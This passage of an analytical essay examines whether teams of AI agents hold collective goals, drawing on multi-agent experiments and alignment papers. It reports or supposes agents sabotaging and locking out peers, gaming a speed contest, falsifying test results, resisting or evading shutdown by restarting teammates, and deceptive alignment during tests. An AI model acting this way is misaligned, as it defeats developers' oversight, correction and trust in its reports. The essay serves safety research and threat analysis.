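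Similar behaviour can also look like coordination. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a project to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name without having agreed on it. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. An observer who sees hundreds of agents act alike should therefore first check whether each would have done so alone.

### Groups that fail to use what their members know

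The pricing agents did well as a group without a common goal, but agents with a common goal can do badly. Anthropic put agents in groups of four and asked each group to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had private facts, and together these showed that the other option was better.

For example, suppose candidate A has three strengths that all four agents know about. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows about only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent sees three strengths for A and one for B. If they share everything they know, B wins by four to three.

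After a discussion, the agents voted. Anthropic ran 400 such trials for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

So these models could weigh the evidence, but most of the groups failed to bring it together. *Temnothorax* colonies show the reverse pattern, but they have recruitment and quorum rules to combine what their ants know, while the Claude agents had only a discussion and a vote. Giving every member a collective-regarding goal wouldn't necessarily have fixed the groups' failure, because an agent can want its group to choose well and still not realize that a fact it hasn't mentioned is the decisive one.

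In a separate study, Anthropic built an AI consultancy and an AI software team whose members had different roles and a common goal. The teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. A worse goal at the level of the team might explain this, but so might the division of labour, if each member assumed that ethical problems were somebody else's job.

### Three copies of one model at war

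Instances of the same model have the same weights, which might suggest that they share a goal. Anthropic tested three such instances at a time, telling each to translate the same program into a different language without mentioning the other two. It ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours.

The instances consistently ended up fighting. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first took control by force and then gave it up.

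The three instructions were incompatible, so the conflict can be explained without a collective goal. The conflict also shows that identical weights are not enough to give a group a common purpose, since different instructions set these agents against one another whatever goals the weights contained.

The truces are harder to explain by the agents' instructions alone. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win. In one of these, the agent working in the language Rust looked for a speed test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, so it was still pursuing its own instruction. Rust won, and the other two agents stopped pursuing their instructions. An agent that wanted only to finish its own translation might join a contest it could win, but after losing it would have a reason to start fighting again. The losers may have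 expected to lose that fight too, or they may have put the agreement, or the interests of the people they were working for, above their instructions.

An experimenter could test this by giving a losing agent a safe chance to take the program back. If it declined, fear of losing another fight would not explain its restraint. The experimenter could then change the written terms of the contest so that the smallest program won instead of the fastest. If all three agents accepted the new winner, even when their own instructions favoured a different program, the written terms would be having the same effect on them as the shared list had on the translation team.

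## How each answer changes the risk of misalignment

A developer whose AI team has scored well has to decide whether to trust it with a new job, and what to change if the team goes wrong. Both decisions depend on what produces the good scores. The collective may represent a goal of its own, as the translation team does if its goal is in the shared list. The members may each represent a collective-regarding goal, as they do if the goal is in all twenty of them. Or the goal may be represented nowhere, in which case there is only a design-like pattern.

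### The argument from a represented goal

The argument that a represented goal makes a collective more dangerous has four premises:

1. Training fixes a collective's behaviour only in the situations that training covers.
2. A goal that the collective represents can therefore differ from the group-level maximand.
3. A system with a represented goal looks for new means when something blocks the old ones.
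4. Correction by the developers may count as a block.

If all four premises are true, a collective could score perfectly in training, competently pursue the wrong outcome afterwards, and work around its developers' attempts to stop it. The premises also apply to single AI systems, and most of the evidence comes from those systems.

### What training leaves open

Suppose developers train the translation team on a shared reward, the number of tests that pass. During training, a separate program runs the tests and marks the results on the shared list, and no member can change the marks. The list therefore shows every test as passing only when every test does pass, and a team that aims for passing tests earns the same reward as a team that aims for a list full of passes. Later, the developers let members edit the list. If 20 tests are still failing, the first team goes on repairing code, but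 the second can change the 20 marks instead.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for this situation, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Its example is a system that learns to label computer code. Even if every label in training is correct, the system might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two predictions differ on adversarial code, which could fool the engineer.

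Developers can respond by training on cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when this succeeds. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, and its reward in each maze is between 0 and 1. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so a training procedure that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

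Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for *minimax regret* as a remedy. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the reward the best policy would get. An adversary picks the mazes where this gap is largest, and the policy is trained to shrink it. The corner-running mouse would keep meeting mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so training could not settle on running to the corner. They prove that if a policy comes within 0.01 of the best result by this measure, it also comes within 0.01 of the best average reward in any mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this type resisted the mistake better than ordinary training did, but not in every case.

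The guarantee assumes that developers can create the situations that separate the goals, and that the reward is right in those situations. Both are harder to achieve for a collective, because each member's situation includes what the other members are doing. If each of 20 members can be working, idle or broken, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations even if the program to translate stays the same. Better training can therefore make the first premise matter less, but is unlikely to make it false.

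### A goal that differs from the maximand

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A system with a design-like pattern need not optimize for anything. In their terms, the *base objective* is the quantity that training uses to select a system, which for a collective is the group-level maximand. If the trained system itself searches among options for those that score well on some objective, that objective is its *mesa-objective*. Having a mesa-objective requires more than representing a goal. The Plan team stores a target, but it just moves a robot when it falls short of that target, without searching through possible plans.

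Their best-known illustration is human evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favoured our ancestors for their inclusive fitness. It produced brains that pursue goals, but few people care how common their genes are in the population. People can therefore act on their goals in ways that reduce their inclusive fitness, for example by deciding not to have children.

One can object that developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, inspect what they have made and train it again. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. But one real case is enough to show that selection for one quantity *can* produce a system that represents another. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI training does this.

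The classic experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, an agent still got past the obstacles but missed the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It happened less often the more often the coin's position varied in training. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

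*Institutional AI* (2026) also describes agents trained with twice as many chests as keys, which kept collecting every key when keys were plentiful, although they needed only half of them. In another case, the language model Gopher had learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression, and it asked a redundant question even when nothing was missing.

These results may be weaker evidence of goals than the name suggests. The rule "keep going right" would produce the same runs as the goal of reaching the end, so the CoinRun agent might have no more of a represented goal than the Fixed team does.

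A newer experiment partly answers this objection. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with another goal object. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. The training reward had not covered such choices, so the agents could have chosen erratically.

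To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent. In their model, the chance that an agent chooses one object over another depends only on the difference in score. An object that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. They estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairings, used them to predict the favourite in the rest, and were right 89.73% of the time. The agents' preferences also followed shape more than colour, although the reward for reaching a red cross doesn't depend on which feature the agent uses to recognize it. So training largely determined what the agents would do in new mazes, but it did so by giving them preferences that nobody had specified.

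Consistent preferences still don't prove that an agent stores a ranking, as the ant colonies showed. Cases with independent evidence of what a system represents give the second premise firmer support. These include the Plan team after an engineer changed its target, and the OpenAI agents that worked for days to satisfy a check that the scorer did not make.

Language models can also generalize badly from a small amount of training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places goal misgeneralization alongside *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model misaligned much more broadly. If every member of a team runs on that model, they may all become misaligned together.

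### When developers get in the way

The third premise is false as a general claim. A thermostat represents a temperature, but it keeps sending the same signal if someone disconnects the heater. The premise holds only for systems that have several means available and can work out which would help. Teams of capable language models meet this condition, and developers value them for it. For example, a good member of the translation team tries a second repair when the first one fails.

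Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, doubt that even these models pursue goals in the way the argument requires. They think a truly general intelligence would question its instructions when events made them absurd. They argue that language models are "plot extenders", which continue a story and can't take responsibility for a plan. But a model can represent a goal without taking responsibility for it. A model that continues a story about overcoming obstacles may still take the next step in overcoming them, and Archer and Suhendra agree that such systems pose risks.

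The fourth premise follows from arithmetic if the system can foresee a correction. Suppose the translation team has a 90% chance of getting all 500 tests to pass if it can finish, and a 40% chance that the developers will stop it first. If it does nothing, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If it can prevent the developers from stopping it, its chance is 90%, so it has an incentive to do so even though its goal is harmless. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the incentive to avoid a human veto serves whatever goal the system actually learned, even if the intended goal was ordinary.

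*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single agent, which gives a reason to expect less risk of misalignment. Preserving itself and acquiring resources would help a system whose goal has no limit in scope or time, but most services have limited tasks. A service that only has to translate one sentence gains nothing from surviving afterwards, and its developers can train it not to waste effort on anything else.

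This is a good reason to give AI teams limited tasks, but the incentive to resist can still exist while the task lasts. The 54% and 90% would be the same for a job that ends on Friday. A limit makes resistance less worthwhile when it takes a lot of effort or resources. A penalty for interfering with the developers could also remove the incentive, provided that the team had learned to care about the penalty and that it outweighed the extra 36 percentage points.

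The argument has a further gap when the goal belongs to the collective. The Plan team didn't resist when an engineer changed its target, because nothing in the team represented the engineer or the change. Similarly, if each member of the translation team has only an instruction to fix one failing test, no member has a reason to defend the shared list, and an engineer can redirect the whole team by editing it. Resistance becomes more likely if members work out what the list is for and adopt that aim. But then the members have goals of their own, and an engineer would have to correct those as well as the list.

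A group might also protect itself without any member setting out to protect the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that agents might come to depend on one another in a way that makes self-preservation a subgoal of the collective, even though a single agent doing the same task would have no such subgoal. For example, translators that need one another's output might restart any teammate that crashes. If a developer then shut the translators down one at a time, those still running might keep restarting the others.

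### Harm without a represented goal

The pipeline has no represented goal for the whole job, so the four-premise argument doesn't apply to it. It can still cause harm in at least three ways.

The maximand itself may be harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from *goal misspecification*, in which the goal that developers or users give a system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate. Similarly, if the pipeline's tests ignore security and the developers keep whichever instructions pass the most tests, they may end up with instructions that produce insecure programs.

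*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a larger example, a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted content, but together they could shift users' political views, even if no bot or shared file represents that shift.

Rules that worked in training may also fail in new conditions. After the arrivals swap, the Fixed team keeps sending six robots to the depot that now needs four. Such a system doesn't resist correction, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that in 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

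Finally, further selection or training may restore what developers removed. Suppose the pipeline's first model tends to omit error-handling code, because no test covers it and shorter programs pass more tests. The developers notice and rewrite the instruction by hand. A few months later, they use the same tests to search for better instructions, and the model starts omitting the code again because shorter programs still score higher.

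*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) imagines a fishing fleet that shows how quickly a behaviour can spread again after most of those who practise it are removed. A radio message warns 100 boats that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on are the only ones to return with a catch. Suppose the harbour authority bans nine of those ten, leaving one boat that ignores warnings and 90 that heed them. If imitation doubles the ratio of boats that ignore warnings to boats that heed them each season, it rises from 1:90 to 16:90 in four seasons. About 15% of boats then ignore warnings, compared with 10% before the ban.

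Drexler uses *tropisms* to mean system-wide tendencies that arise from local incentives without any agent planning them. For example, useful software that doesn't disrupt its own operation tends to stay in use, so the software around us tends to be good at staying in use. A collective may likewise seem to resist correction after several rounds of selection. An investigator who searched its messages and memory for a plan to resist would find none, because the apparent resistance comes from the developers' own procedure for choosing what to keep.

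### When every member has the goal

Suppose the developers discover that all twenty members of the translation team care about how the list looks, and they replace one member. If the replacement runs on the same weights and the goal is in those weights, it will have the same goal. If it runs on a different model, the other nineteen still have the goal, and they may take over any work that the replacement refuses to do.

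The newcomer may also pick up the goal from its teammates. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* cites research by Douglas and colleagues on what language models identify with, which may be their weights, a single running instance or a persona. A conversation can easily change what a model identifies with, which affects what it does. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that messages from other agents could have led some of the agents in the OpenAI incident to increasingly see themselves as parts of a swarm. This is a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to clear a team's messages when they replace its members.

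Correcting all the members at once would be better. Drexler points out that AI agents, unlike people, can share what they learn. A central training process can collect the experience of thousands of copies, correct a mistake once and send the correction to all of them.

Retraining may not remove the goal completely, though. In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. For example, an agent that first learned to seek red crosses might keep some preference for crosses after learning to seek black rings. And if a team mixes models from several companies, no single developer can retrain them all.

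Drexler also suggests making the members different. Collusion is harder when there are many AI systems, when their knowledge and roles differ, and when one defector can spoil the plan. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching a falsified test result. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only about 3% of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they all miss it 50% of the time. Sharing weights therefore makes a team worse at catching its own errors, although it also makes the team easier for its developers to correct.

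It isn't enough for each member to have a good goal, either. Bariach and Law observe that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a collective, partly because agents that show restraint can lose out to agents that don't. Members could also care sincerely about their own group but give little weight to anyone outside it.

### The three cases side by side

| | The collective represents a goal | The members represent a collective-regarding goal | Only a design-like pattern |
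|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour in new conditions** | Works towards the stored outcome, by new means if its members can find any | Each member pursues what it takes to be the group's good, and members may disagree | Follows the same rules, whether or not they still serve the maximand |
| **Response to correction** | Changes course if someone edits the stored goal, but may not if someone only replaces members | Remaining members carry on and may pass the goal to a new one | Doesn't resist, but later selection or training may undo the correction |
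| **What inspection could find** | A shared record, or a pattern of activity spread across members | Similar states in every member, perhaps due to shared weights | Rules and local goals, but no state that stands for the group's outcome |
| **Where a remedy must act** | On the stored goal and on whatever can rewrite it | On all the members, and on the messages between them | On the maximand, the rules and the selection procedure |

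A collective with a goal of its own isn't always the most dangerous of the three cases. It may be the easiest to correct if the goal is in a file that engineers can read, but it would be much harder to correct if the goal existed only as a pattern across the internal activity of many networks. The middle case may be more worrying than a goal in a readable file, because capable members can understand a correction, foresee it and help one another avoid it.

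A remedy for one case can fail in another. Editing the list does little if members have already adopted its aim, and retraining the members of the pipeline does little if the developers keep selecting with the same flawed tests. The developers should therefore identify which case they have before relying on one remedy, or apply several at once.

### Groups that nobody planned

The translation team's developers at least know they have a team, but a collective might also form among AI systems that different people built for different purposes.

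Drexler thinks people have too readily assumed that a system made of rational AI agents must act as one powerful agent, and calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents into one. Rational agents can also get stuck with an outcome that all of them would like to change. A customer can play one service off against another, which would make no sense if they were a single agent. And some services exist to criticize others, so their users benefit from the conflict.

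This is a good argument against expecting every collection of AI services to become a single maximizer, but it doesn't rule out that some will. Drexler accepts that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, and concludes that the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". People might also deliberately build agents with open-ended goals. One of Drexler's examples is a system with internet access that learns to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It might profit by betting that a share price will fall and then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

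*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides the danger into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. An emergent capability could arise if separate AI tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesize chemicals could together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. To explain emergent goals, the paper compares AI systems to termites. It may be unreasonable to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but we can predict what the colony does by ascribing that goal to it. The paper lists power-seeking, self-preservation and competition with other groups among the dangerous goals that might emerge this way.

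These are as-if goals, and the evidence for them was thin in February 2025, when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cited no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of collective agency that was an obvious risk. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 showed that advanced agents can form a dangerous collective without anyone planning it, but it did not show that such a collective has its own goal. As the essay *AI: the swarm is here* points out, the agents needed an objective, useful abilities, an environment with weaknesses to exploit and a way to share what they found, but not a commander who understood the whole operation.

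It may also be unclear who has to repair an unplanned group or pay for the damage. In *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List describes a *responsibility gap*, in which a company or an AI system causes harm that nobody can trace to particular people. The law can close this gap for companies by holding the company itself liable and taking its assets, but it is much less clear what a court could take from a swarm.

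### Does only behaviour matter for safety?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* follows Dennett in ascribing goals to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group does. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise judge collective agency by behaviour. This approach suits safety work well because a falsified test result does the same damage whatever produced it. An investigator who looked only for represented goals would miss the harm the pipeline can do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that methods for finding goals inside one network may not work easily on a goal that emerges from a group.

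Developers need to predict behaviour they haven't seen yet. Before members could edit the list, the team that aimed for passing tests and the team that aimed for a list full of passes had identical records, so studying those records could not have shown which team would falsify its results. Hubinger and colleagues explain that once training is over, a system's actions no longer depend on the quantity that training used to select it. If the system searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, that objective shapes what it does in new situations.

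What a system does depends on its beliefs about the world as well as its goal, so knowing the goal isn't enough to predict its behavior. For example, a team that aims for a list full of passes will do honest work as long as it doesn't know it can edit the list. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the related point that understanding an agent's model of the world can help predict its decisions in unfamiliar conditions.

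Someone who thinks only behaviour matters can reply that the developers should have run more tests, such as giving the team a copy of the list to edit and watching what it did. That would probably have worked, and it would have been less work than interpreting twenty networks. But testing wouldn't help with situations that nobody thought of or that are too dangerous to try out.

Tests can also mislead if the system recognizes them. In one version of this, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*, a system with a different goal learns enough about the training objective to pursue it as a means to its own end. Such a team might leave the marks alone during every test because it expected the developers to give it more freedom afterwards. More tests of the same kind would then only make the developers more confident. Evidence about internal states could distinguish such a team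 from an aligned one, if engineers knew how to find that evidence.

Developers can use their knowledge of how they trained a system as evidence, alongside its behaviour and internal states. Brown and Young developed a method, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's choices in new mazes from its training history. It uses a few numbers to represent how much the agent values features such as shape and colour, simulates how each stage of training would change those numbers, and derives the agent's likely choices from them. The predictions fitted well, even though the method didn't examine the trained network. But these were small agents in simple mazes, with at most two stages of training, and nobody has shown that the method works for a team of language models.

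The behavioural view is right that what a collective does or would do makes it unsafe, but evidence other than past behaviour can still be worth collecting. Tests of behaviour may be enough if developers can rehearse the situations that matter and tolerate a few mistakes. If the first mistake could be disastrous, or the collective may know when someone is testing it, developers also need evidence about its goals and beliefs. They would still have to check that evidence against behaviour, as the engineer did by changing the Plan team's target.
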